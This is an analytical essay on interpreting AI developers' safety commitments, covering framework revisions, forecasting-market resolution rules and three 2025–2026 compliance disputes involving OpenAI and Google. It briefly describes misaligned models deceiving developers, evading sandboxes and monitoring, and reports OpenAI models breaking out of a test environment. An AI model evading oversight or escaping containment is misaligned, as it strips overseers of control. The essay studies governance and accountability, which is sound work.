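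While some argue that strict reading discourages promises, Kisor's lawyers argued to the Supreme Court that deference encourages agencies to write vague rules, because an agency can later choose whatever meaning suits it. Kagan and three colleagues answered that "scarcely an anecdote" supported this. They thought agencies had stronger reasons to be clear. Clear rules are easier to obey, regulated businesses ask for precision, and an agency that writes a vague rule risks losing in court or having the next administration reinterpret the rule.

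Few of those reasons carry over to an AI company. A large customer may ask for precise commitments, but a company has less reason than an agency to want an effective rule, because the rule restricts the company itself. If readers defer generously, a company that writes vaguely would also run little risk of having its reading rejected. So the worry that deference encourages vagueness is more plausible for companies than for agencies, though it may still be wrong. Nobody appears to have directly measured how the strictness of readers affects what companies promise.

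The closest evidence is a record of how companies revise their frameworks. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version he could retrieve of twelve developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments, ranging from a firm "must" to a permissive "may", across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible person, strength, disclosure or consequence.

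For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. If the account didn't mention the change, he classed the change as silent. If the account mentioned only the general subject, for example by reporting that procedural commitments had changed, he classed the change as partially announced. His strict measure counts both classes as unidentified, and his lenient measure counts only the silent changes.

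| Finding | Share | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to existing commitments that weaken, remove or relocate them | 75% | 230 of 306 |
| Material changes not identified, strict measure | 64% | 252 of 392 |
| Material changes not identified, lenient measure | 30% | 118 of 392 |
| Weakenings not identified, strict measure | 70% | 130 of 187 |
| Strengthenings not identified, strict measure | 52% | 28 of 54 |

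The figures on identification cover only eight pairs, because xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. In seven of the eight, the company was more likely to leave a weakening unidentified than to leave a strengthening unidentified. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for models that speed up AI research, originally gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example, but the next version referred only to "historical rates". DeepMind's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened".

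Zhu doesn't infer that companies hid anything, since the people who write a changelog may be proudest of what they added. His figures also depend on judgements that other readers might make differently. A Claude model did the first round of classification, Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, and the later reliability checks also used Claude models. No other person classified the changes independently. Two further models, given a sample of 50 entries, agreed closely with him on which changes were material, but less closely on how fully companies had announced them. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, so the lenient figure is more reliable than the strict one. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

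The 75% figure leaves out the 173 new commitments that companies added, which matter for the argument about discouraged promises. If we include them, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes. That doesn't show that the frameworks grew stronger overall, because the count gives adding a "may" the same weight as removing a "must". A company that responded to strict critics by replacing ten firm promises with twenty soft ones would appear in these figures to have promised more.

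SB 53 made frameworks enforceable from January 2026, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In the six revisions that companies completed before then, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% in the six completed afterwards. New commitments also rose from 52 to 121, by Zhu's count. If legal risk made companies promise less, we would expect the share of weakening changes to rise and the number of new commitments to fall.

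But this comparison can't show what caused the difference. Meta's 2026 revision accounts for 57 of the later additions, and SB 53 requires large developers to cover ten topics, which would produce new text whatever companies thought of the penalties. Some companies may also have cut risky promises in 2025, once they knew the law was coming. The data cover only companies that published a framework, so they omit any promise that a cautious lawyer blocked before publication, which is the loss that matters most to the argument.

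The earlier revisions are more informative. Before 2026 no statute penalised a company for departing from its framework, so in practice companies had almost complete deference. Most of the changes they made to existing commitments still weakened them, so lenient reading was evidently not enough to preserve the promises. Competition, new evidence about risks and second thoughts about cost could each explain the weakening. A better test would compare clauses that drew public accusations of breach with similar clauses that did not, to see which group companies weakened more at the next revision.

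### Anthropic's revised policy

Anthropic made the largest revision in Zhu's data. In 2026 it replaced version 2.2 of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with version 3.0, and loosened the commitments it had undertaken to keep on its own. Of the 86 material changes Zhu counted, 56 weakened, removed or relocated commitments, four strengthened them and 26 added new ones.

Anthropic publicly explained at length why it was loosening the unilateral commitments. But its account described groups of changes without listing them one by one, and 27 of the 86 went unmentioned even on the lenient measure. For example, the account didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits into a separate compliance document. Anthropic had published a marked-up copy showing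 every edit for five of its other six revisions, but not for this one.

A company's explanation of such a change is evidence of how it justifies the decision. It can't establish that the company would have kept the old commitments if its critics had been gentler, even if the company sincerely believes it would have. A company under commercial pressure also has reason to prefer an explanation that puts the blame elsewhere.

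The revision weakens the argument that companies need deference because the science changes faster than the text. Anthropic thought its old commitments were wrong, so it rewrote them. SB 53 allows any large developer to do the same, as long as it publishes and justifies the change. Under *Kisor*, an agency can't create a new rule while claiming to interpret the old one. A company with an outdated promise can amend it openly, and until it does, readers can fairly hold it to the version in force. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 may deserve weight in interpreting version 3.0, but they can't change what version 2.2 required of models released under it.

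## Fixing the meaning in advance, as forecasters do

The first four approaches interpret a promise after a company has published it. A fifth view is that this is too late, and that the company should state in advance how people will decide whether it kept the promise. Forecasters already work this way, because nobody can score a prediction or pay out a bet without establishing what happened. Their methods would have prevented several disputes about AI commitments. But prediction markets with detailed rules still had disputes over hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and 2026, and a company can pass a precise test without making its models safer.

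### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events and are later scored for accuracy. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend that authors imagine handing their question to a clairvoyant. The question passes if the clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened, without having to ask what the author meant. The guidelines credit this test to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, though decision analysts had long used a similar "clarity test".

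The question "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails the clairvoyance test because countries now rarely declare war and often describe their attacks as something else. Another of Metaculus' failing examples is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" A clairvoyant could have a complete record of the AI's behaviour and still not know what counts as a goal or how to tell one goal from another.

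OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute also fails the clairvoyant test, even though it includes a number. A clairvoyant who knew how OpenAI would use every chip until July 2027 would still have to ask which schedule and which teams the company had meant. The Seoul phrase "adequately mitigated" fails because it sets no threshold, so a clairvoyant who knew about every future attack on a model still couldn't say how many successful attacks are too many.

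Ordinary verbs can be ambiguous too. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" Expanding could mean that the robotaxi company announces a London service, gets a testing permit or carries its first paying passenger, and these could happen months apart. If Harrow promises outside testing before it "releases" a model, the clairvoyant would need to know whether a preview for fifty customers counts as a release.

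When a question is too broad for any single definition, Metaculus suggests asking several narrow questions instead. "Will the US decline as a world power?" might become three questions about whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will exceed 200% of GDP. None of these is the same as decline, but the three answers together would give a reader a fair idea of whether it had happened.

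### What the criteria contain

Resolution criteria are the written conditions for settling a forecasting question. Metaculus wants them to leave "little room for discretion", so question writers have to define their terms, describe likely borderline cases and say how each would count. They also have to give dates and times with a time zone, since the same moment can fall on 30 June in Washington and 1 July in Kyiv.

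Authors should also name the source that will establish the facts, preferably a regular public one, and a substitute in case it disappears. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events, ranks its sources. For sports results, its *ENTITYOUTCOME* contract puts the competition's governing body first, then the official website or data feed, then broadcasters and news agencies. If two sources disagree, the higher-ranked one prevails.

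Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires reviewers to check that a question's headline doesn't make a stronger or weaker claim than its resolution criteria. Metaculus also strongly discourages changing a question once people have started forecasting. Its administrators, rather than the question's author, decide the outcome, and they generally reject questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to settle. Few questions about AI safety commitments could be settled that quickly, though Metaculus makes exceptions for important questions.

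The criteria need a fallback rule for when the normal procedure fails, because even careful authors miss things. Metaculus' *Question Template*, an older form for authors, has a line for stating when a question should resolve as ambiguous. Metaculus now distinguishes between ambiguous and annulled questions. A question resolves as "ambiguous" if the facts remain unclear, for example because reports conflict. Administrators annul a question if its wording is unclear even though the facts are known, or if it rested on a mistaken assumption. In both cases, nobody gains or loses points.

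Without a fallback, the parties may have to define a question's terms after the event. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. Near the deadline at the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as a restaurant or as "regularly" selling something. The parties needed an arbiter, who had to define these terms as well as settle the bet.

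### How Polymarket and Kalshi settle a market

On a prediction market, people buy "yes" or "no" shares on whether a future event will happen. A share pays $1 if its prediction is correct and nothing otherwise, so a "yes" share that costs 20 cents implies roughly a 20% chance. Because each side's gain is the other's loss, these markets severely test whether written criteria can prevent arguments.

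Polymarket's international platform leaves most decisions to UMA, a cryptocurrency project that runs an "oracle", a system for reporting real-world facts to software on a blockchain. According to Polymarket, the procedure has up to five steps:

1. Anyone can propose an outcome by putting up a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone else can challenge the proposal by putting up the same amount. If nobody does, the market settles, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
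3. A first challenge starts a second round, with a new proposal and a new chance to object.
4. If someone challenges the second proposal too, the two sides present evidence on UMA's online forum for 24 to 48 hours.
5. Holders of UMA's tokens then vote, which takes about two more days.

Polymarket can publish a clarification while a market is open, but the clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, reports that about 98.5% of markets settle without a token vote.

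Votes count in proportion to the tokens each voter holds and stay secret until voting ends. Voters can lose some of their tokens if they vote against the majority. The designers reason that each voter expects the others to report the truth, so telling the truth is the safest way to end up in the majority. This works well for football scores, but the system rewards agreement, and when a word is vague, a voter may do better by guessing how others will read it than by working out what it means. Polymarket's clarifications give everyone an obvious answer to agree on. Shepstone cites an analysis which found that UMA's voters had never overturned a clarification.

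Kalshi decides outcomes itself. It files each contract's terms with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of such exchanges. Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* explains that after a contract expires, the company applies those terms to information from the source they name. Traders can ask Kalshi to settle a market but can't force a decision. If the outcome is in doubt, Kalshi can refer it to an Outcome Review Committee, whose decision is binding. Under Rule 6.3(c) of its rulebook, Kalshi can also settle an unresolvable market at the last traded price, which gives each side part of the money.

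Kalshi's traders have no independent appeal, and even a clear test can still be applied wrongly. The San Francisco 49ers won 12 games, but in January 2026 Kalshi refunded people who had bet on them to win more than 10.5, instead of paying their winnings. According to Shepstone, Kalshi paid in full only after a journalist's account of the mistake had drawn more than a million views.

### A suit, a minerals deal and a halftime show

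On 22 May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on the question "Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?", to be settled by a "consensus of credible reporting". In late June the Ukrainian president, who usually wore military-style clothes, came to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a button-up shirt, 404 Media reported. Someone proposed settling the market as "yes", and others challenged the proposal. On 1 July Polymarket stated that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed a suit, even though an account called Polymarket Intel had described the outfit as one. Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* notes that Polymarket soon relabelled that account "community run".

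UMA's voters chose "no" by 93.25% to 5.44% in a market with $242 million in total trades, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. Losing traders complained that large token holders had manipulated the vote. In June, before that vote, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, had said that voters had a strong incentive to follow Polymarket's rules, as Craig reported for DL News. The voters also had a precedent, since UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit, as The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* points out.

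The main fault was vagueness. Everyone had seen the photographs, and the disagreement was about which clothes count as a suit. A one-line definition, such as "a jacket and trousers made from the same cloth", would probably have settled it. Naming news reports as the source made things worse. They are good evidence of whether a summit took place, but reporters have no agreed standard for "suit", and most weren't trying to answer Polymarket's question. An AI company that promised to follow "the consensus of experts" on whether its safeguards are adequate would have the same problem.

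A dispute three months earlier had more to do with the voters. Polymarket traders had bet more than $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to President Trump's minerals deal before April 2025. The market resolved to "yes", although the two governments had no official agreement and didn't sign one until 30 April. "Agree" is somewhat ambiguous, since it can mean accepting a deal in principle. But critics mostly blamed one large token holder who, according to Shepstone, cast five million tokens from three accounts, about a quarter of the vote. Polymarket called the situation "unprecedented" but gave no refunds.

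A quarter of the votes isn't a majority, but smaller voters have a financial reason to vote with a large holder they expect to win. The procedure Polymarket describes doesn't stop people from betting on a market and then voting on its outcome. The complaint was therefore about voters with a stake in the result. Better wording would have left them less room to interpret the question in their own favor, but they would still have had that stake.

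During Bad Bunny's halftime show at the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage and seemed to mouth some lyrics. Kalshi had a market on whether she would perform. Under its rules, singing and dancing counted as performing, but "just dancing in the background" didn't. Kalshi decided it couldn't tell whether she had sung, and used Rule 6.3(c) to pay 26 cents for each "yes" share and 74 cents for each "no" share. Polymarket paid "yes" in full, relying on media reports that she had performed. Traders had put $47.3 million into Kalshi's halftime markets, and one of them complained to the CFTC, seeking $3,700.

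"Performing" is vague, but Kalshi had anticipated that and defined in advance what would count. It still had difficulty, partly because television viewers didn't know whether Cardi B was singing, as a clairvoyant would have. A question can therefore pass the clairvoyance test and still be impossible to settle. Many AI commitments have this problem. "We will never shorten a safety test to meet a launch date" is fairly clear, but outsiders can't check it unless the company agrees to publish its test schedules.

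### One death, four contracts

In January 2026, Kalshi opened a market called "Ali Khamenei out as Supreme Leader?" According to the summary shown to traders, if Iran's leader "leaves office before March 1, 2026, then the market resolves to yes". But under the full rules, if he left office solely because he died, Kalshi would settle at the last traded price before his death. On 28 February, American and Israeli strikes killed him. Kalshi paused trading that afternoon and applied the exception for death.

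Two traders, Risch and Gliksman, sued Kalshi in March. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) puts trading across all the contract dates at about $54 million. Risch had paid about $85 for 1,110 "yes" contracts with the March deadline, which would have paid him $1,110. The plaintiffs allege that Kalshi didn't adequately disclose the exception, kept taking bets while reports of the death spread, and advertised the market that same day. They also quote an email in which Kalshi conceded that many users "did not have a full understanding of the rules".

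Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, replied that the exception had been in the published rules from the start and that nobody had lost money, because Kalshi had reimbursed all fees and net losses. Breen's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that some traders disputed this. Particle.news' *Kalshi Sets Pre-Death Payout Rule After Khamenei Bet Dispute* puts the payments at $2.2 million.

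Kalshi had foreseen the event and written a rule for it, but its wording was ambiguous because "leaves office" naturally includes dying in the summary and excludes it in the rules. Metaculus' check on headlines is meant to catch this kind of mismatch. The plaintiffs could also argue that Kalshi had a conflict of interest, because it wrote the rules and decided the outcome, and a sister company traded on its exchange. But they would still need evidence that this affected the decision.

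Other platforms had taken bets on the same leader with different wording, which Breen compares.

| Platform | What traders bet on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Khamenei leaves office by a set date, with an exception for death | Last traded price before his death |
| Polymarket | He is out by 28 February, according to a "consensus of credible reporting" | Dispute over whether the reports amounted to a consensus in time |
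| Gemini | He remains in office through 31 March or a later date | "No" |
| PredictIt | He resigns, is removed, leaves or "otherwise" vacates office by 1 May | "Yes" |

Gemini and PredictIt settled their markets easily. This was partly luck, because their deadlines were weeks away and nobody had to establish what reporters knew on the evening of 28 February. PredictIt's use of the word "otherwise" also helped, because it covered ways of leaving office that the drafter hadn't listed. A precise test can safely include a broad word when the event is easy to recognise.

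### Cases the criteria miss

Critics can point out that no list of conditions is complete. In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Polymarket traders had bet more than $10.5 million on whether the United States would invade, and many expected to be paid. But the rules required "US military operations intended to establish control" over territory, and Polymarket ruled that the capture didn't qualify. The drafter had probably imagined an occupation or a limited strike, but not a raid that removed the head of state.

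Definitions can also bring in new vague words, such as "control" or "permanent". In June 2026, a $345 million Polymarket market on peace with Iran stalled because traders disagreed about whether an interim agreement met a requirement of "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

Incomplete criteria are still better than none. Traders who read the Venezuelan definition before betting at least knew that the aim of an operation mattered and that a raid might not count. Drafters can also learn from a failure. Within days of the Khamenei dispute, Kalshi filed a general rule that lets it halt trading when it reasonably believes that a contract's main subject has died or is about to die. An AI company could likewise improve its test after each dispute, provided it applied the new version only to later models.

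The 98.5% of Polymarket markets that settle without a vote also support this reply, though not very strongly. Many of them concern scores and prices, which are much easier to check than the quality of a company's safeguards.

Annulment is less useful for safety commitments than for forecasts. If Metaculus annuls a question, nobody's score changes, and a market that cancels a bet can return the stakes. But annulling Harrow's testing promise because it was too unclear to apply would leave the model on sale without the protection the public expected. A company could also benefit from annulment by writing a test that was likely to prove too vague to use. The fallback for a promise should therefore require something of the company, such as delaying the release until outside testers have settled the doubtful point.

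### The letter and the spirit

Precise criteria can also give a clear answer that almost everyone thinks is wrong. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. The rules clearly required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which was a reasonable source to name. North Korea launched a missile in time, but the Department never confirmed it, so the market resolved to "no".

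Forecasters disagree about how much an author's intention should count in such cases. *Systematizing epistemics*, an essay on the principles for resolving forecasts, proposes that intent should guide the decision by default when a question is ambiguous, and recommends that authors explain their motives. The suit question would have been easier to resolve if its author had said whether it was about tailoring or about Zelensky giving up his wartime dress. Explaining the motive wouldn't have helped with the missile question, which wasn't ambiguous. That question needed a second source, such as the South Korean or Japanese military.

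Following the spirit of a question can cost bettors money, because they choose a price according to the written rules. One reviewer quoted by Shepstone complained that nobody could predict whether Polymarket would apply the strict wording or "the spirit of the market". A safety commitment has no bettors, so its readers can give more weight to purpose without causing anyone to lose a bet. But Harrow's engineers still need to know what to do before they release a model. Harrow could address both concerns by adding a purpose clause and specifying whether the clause or the test prevails if they conflict.

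### Passing the test without being safer

The most serious objection is that a forecaster usually can't control the event being forecast, whereas a company controls whether it meets its own criterion. Suppose Harrow replaces "appropriate testing" with "an outside firm will test every model for ten working days before any customer can use it". The new wording passes the clairvoyance test fairly well, but Harrow could keep this promise without making its customers any safer. It could hire a firm with no experience of biological risks, give it a slow connection to the model and ignore its findings.

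Parallel Forecast's *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" among the ways technical questions go wrong. These are mostly accidents in a forecasting tournament, but a company under pressure to launch may look for them, and its lawyers will be good at finding them. Precise wording could even make things worse if staff who used to ask whether a model was safe now ask only whether it has had its ten days.

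Harrow could partly solve this by following Metaculus' advice on broad questions and promising several things that are hard to fake together, such as the length of the tests, the testers' qualifications, their access to the model and the publication of their report. Each addition makes it harder to comply in name only, and a published report would let outsiders see whether the testers found anything that Harrow ignored. But a determined company could still meet every condition and learn very little about its model.

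Harrow could also keep the broad promise and add the tests to it: "We will not release a model until its safeguards are adequate, and at a minimum they must pass the following tests." Releasing a model whose safeguards failed a test would break the promise, whatever "adequate" means. If the safeguards passed every test, critics could still argue that they were inadequate, but would need evidence of a danger the tests had missed. Someone would still have to decide whether to resolve doubts about the meaning of "adequate" against Harrow, interpret the word according to the promise's purpose, or accept Harrow's own reasonable judgement.

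## Three disputes, judged under each rule

The choice of rule matters less in practice than one might expect from the arguments for each rule. Of three disputes from 2025 and 2026, it clearly changes the verdict only in the one over Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers, it mostly changes the size of the breach. In the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, nearly every rule counts against the company. All three verdicts also depend partly on facts that outsiders can't check.

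### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but treated it as "High" as a precaution because it couldn't rule this out.

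OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table that lists the risks and required safeguards for each rating. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, one item requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Appendix C.2 describes these safeguards. A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

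That item contains no condition about autonomy. But the risks described in the column beside it include a model getting past OpenAI's sandboxes and monitoring "[i]n conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

OpenAI had not put misalignment safeguards of the required standard in place. It was monitoring its staff's use of Codex, but not in real time, and it conceded in the system card that this would not be adequate for a formal report on such safeguards. It added that it had "recently realized" its framework was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every High-rated cyber model needs these safeguards when used internally. OpenAI wrote that it meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

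The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI replied that the model "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations, which test related abilities, and that its internal experts agreed (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him and that OpenAI was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed them.

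OpenAI's reading is at least possible. The table presents the safeguards as responses to specific risks and ties the risk of a model escaping control to autonomy. At least one outsider had also noticed the ambiguity before the dispute began. A footnote in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that the safeguards may apply only to models with long-range autonomy, and adds "it's not clear". The review calls OpenAI "very untrustworthy" on safety, so AI Lab Watch had no reason to invent an excuse for the company.

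The rest of the framework supports the Midas Project's reading. Appendix C.2 lists five kinds of claim that OpenAI can use to show it has dealt with the risk of misalignment. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which OpenAI would support with evaluations showing that the model can't act autonomously. If the requirement applied only to autonomous models, this way of meeting it would make no sense.

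OpenAI's reading also makes the cybersecurity item largely redundant. A separate table in the framework covers long-range autonomy, and its "potential response" is to require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also rated High in any tracked category, which would already include cybersecurity. OpenAI told the public in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that its thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". A reader of that announcement would not expect a second, unstated threshold.

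Both readings exempt a model that lacks long-range autonomy, but they differ on the burden of proof. The Midas Project's reading requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks this autonomy, while under OpenAI's reading the duty begins only once there is evidence that the model has it. This difference probably decides the case, because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust evaluations or threshold for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands. OpenAI assumed the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule it out, but it didn't apply the same caution to autonomy.

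A reasonable outsider would therefore probably find that OpenAI broke its promise. Anyone still in doubt could apply contra proferentem, which is easy here because OpenAI has called its own wording ambiguous.

Reading for purpose also counts against OpenAI, though less firmly than reading the text does. The safeguards are meant to keep a capable model from acting alone against its developers, so they would achieve little for a model that can't act alone. But a precaution is most useful when nobody can measure the danger, and OpenAI couldn't measure it in February.

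OpenAI's reading doesn't qualify for deference. The note was an official statement of a possible reading, but it first appeared with the release, so it couldn't show that OpenAI had settled on this reading before deciding what to do. OpenAI also had no past practice to cite, since it had never rated a model High in cybersecurity. Without deference, the outsider's reading stands. Of the approaches here, only a looser form of deference that ignored when the note appeared would clear OpenAI.

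### Risk tiers that never appeared

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. The older Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. Anthropic has a similar pair. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic wrote a thinner Frontier Compliance Framework for the law and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework.

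OpenAI's new framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes a model evading its developer. It describes three tiers of increasing capability for most categories. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had then released GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a tier in any category. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

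Forlini describes the framework as a commitment to give each new model a tier in all four categories, but OpenAI promised less. It wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It set no tiers for manipulation, which it thinks it can often handle better by monitoring models after release, and it described most of its tiers for loss of control as exploratory. It promised to record its assessment results in a model report and publish "details" in system cards or elsewhere at launch, but did not expressly promise to publish a tier.

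Even so, the framework contains some firm statements. OpenAI wrote that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and that it reviews the tiers in each category before accepting any remaining risk. It also equated its model report with the transparency report that SB 53 requires. In that report, a large developer must summarise the assessments made under its framework. The public should therefore be able to learn something about each of the three risks.

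OpenAI did publish ratings under the Preparedness Framework, so the dispute depends partly on whether an equivalent assessment can count as keeping the promise. New York's highest court answered a similar question in contract law in *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921). A builder had agreed to use pipe made by the Reading company, but by an oversight installed pipe of the same quality from other factories. The owner refused to make the final payment. The court held that the builder had substantially performed the contract, and that the owner could deduct only the difference in value, which was almost nothing.

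The cyber ratings fit this principle well. The new framework's Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of "Critical" almost word for word, and Tier 2 closely follows "High". OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so anyone with both documents can work out that it belongs in Tier 3. The biological tiers match similarly. OpenAI has less excuse than the builder, since it wrote both sets of labels and could easily have printed the second, but a reader lost almost no information.

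Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has no rating for it. The framework tracks whether a model can speed up AI research, which overlaps with part of the category. But the higher tiers for loss of control also depend on whether a model can evade monitoring, and the framework lists related abilities only as subjects for research. OpenAI therefore appears to have omitted part of the assessment rather than substituted an equivalent. It could argue that assigning tiers was not yet practicable, but it would have to explain why it had published them in May. Outsiders also had good reason to want this assessment before Astra's release, because OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment in July.

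A reasonable outsider would therefore find a breach only for loss of control. Under contra proferentem the breach is wider, because OpenAI left it unclear whether it would publish the tiers. A strict reader could therefore require them for cyber offence and weapons too, although those breaches would be minor. Even under this rule, OpenAI would not have to publish a tier for manipulation, because no reasonable reading of the framework includes one. Reading for purpose again limits the breach to loss of control, since the aim is to inform the public about serious risks, and the older ratings did that for the other risks.

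OpenAI has a much better claim to deference here than it did in February. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach in its 28 May announcement, before it released any of the three models. That supports treating the older ratings as its way of assessing cyber and biological risks. That statement doesn't justify the gap on loss of control, because accepting OpenAI's reading there would remove a whole category from the new framework.

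### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the "experimental" release

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as an experimental version of its most intelligent model. Within days it opened the model to free users of its Gemini app. In early April, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the company had not yet published a model card, its version of a system card, because the release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. Google published the card on 16 April, and critics said it gave few safety details.

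In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to set a timetable for publishing safety reports. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had helped check the model.

The Seoul text supports the parliamentarians' case less than they might hope. Google promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to be publicly transparent about how it carries out its commitments, but it did not promise a separate public report on every model. If Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before 25 March, it could have kept the promise to assess risks without telling anyone the results that day.

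The White House pledge of July 2023 supports the complaint better. Google promised to publish reports on all new significant "public releases" within the pledge's scope, with no exception for experimental ones. A company might reasonably say that a test with a few hundred invited users is not a public release. But once anyone with a free account could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, the release was public, and the label "experimental" described mainly how finished the model was. Google therefore owed a report before general availability.

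The pledge has no deadline, so it is harder to judge whether three weeks was too long. Companies usually publish these reports with the model, which supports a duty to report on the day of release. But the custom had exceptions. For example, OpenAI published the system card for its deep research tool in February 2025, about three weeks after launch. A reasonable outsider could call Google's report late without finding that the company had clearly broken the pledge, and the accuser has the burden of proof.

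Other rules lead to harsher results for Google. Contra proferentem would make the report due on release, though it applies less strongly here because the White House helped to write the pledge. Reading for purpose would also make the report due on release, because people need to know a model's limits and safety test results while they decide whether to use it, and many had already been using this one for weeks. Google deserves no deference on the meaning of "public release", because interpreting that phrase requires no technical expertise.

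Google faced a related complaint a year later. According to Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, the company updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode in February 2026, and the updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A score more than twice as high is clearly material, even though the term is vague. Google first answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led the Midas Project to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

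### How much the rule changes

| Rule | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI's risk tiers | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable outsider | Probably broken. The appendix makes lack of autonomy something OpenAI must show | Broken for loss of control. The older ratings cover cyber and biological risks | Not clearly broken. Google owed a report, but the pledge sets no deadline |
| Doubt against the author | Broken. OpenAI itself calls the wording ambiguous | Broken for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI left publication unclear | Broken if the rule applies, but the White House helped to write the pledge |
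| Purpose | Probably broken. Caution matters most when nobody can measure autonomy | Broken for loss of control. The public got no substitute for that assessment | Broken. People used the model for three weeks without the report |
| Deference | Probably broken. OpenAI's reading came too late to earn deference | Broken for loss of control. OpenAI's earlier statement supports only the other ratings | Not clearly broken. Google earns no deference, but the missing deadline still helps it |
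| Pre-set criteria | No verdict. OpenAI set no threshold for autonomy | No verdict. OpenAI set no test for what it must publish | No verdict. The pledge defines neither "release" nor a due date |

These verdicts depend on judgements that other readers might make differently, especially about how long Google could reasonably take. Someone who thinks a report on a public model is useless unless it comes out on the first day would find against Google under every rule except pre-set criteria.

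Pre-set criteria don't settle any of the three disputes because the drafters wrote none that cover the disputed points. A reader can't add them afterwards without choosing a side. One sentence in each text would have settled each dispute. OpenAI could have written that misalignment safeguards apply "whether or not the model shows long-range autonomy", or that they apply only if it does. The White House pledge could have required a report on the day the general public first gets access.

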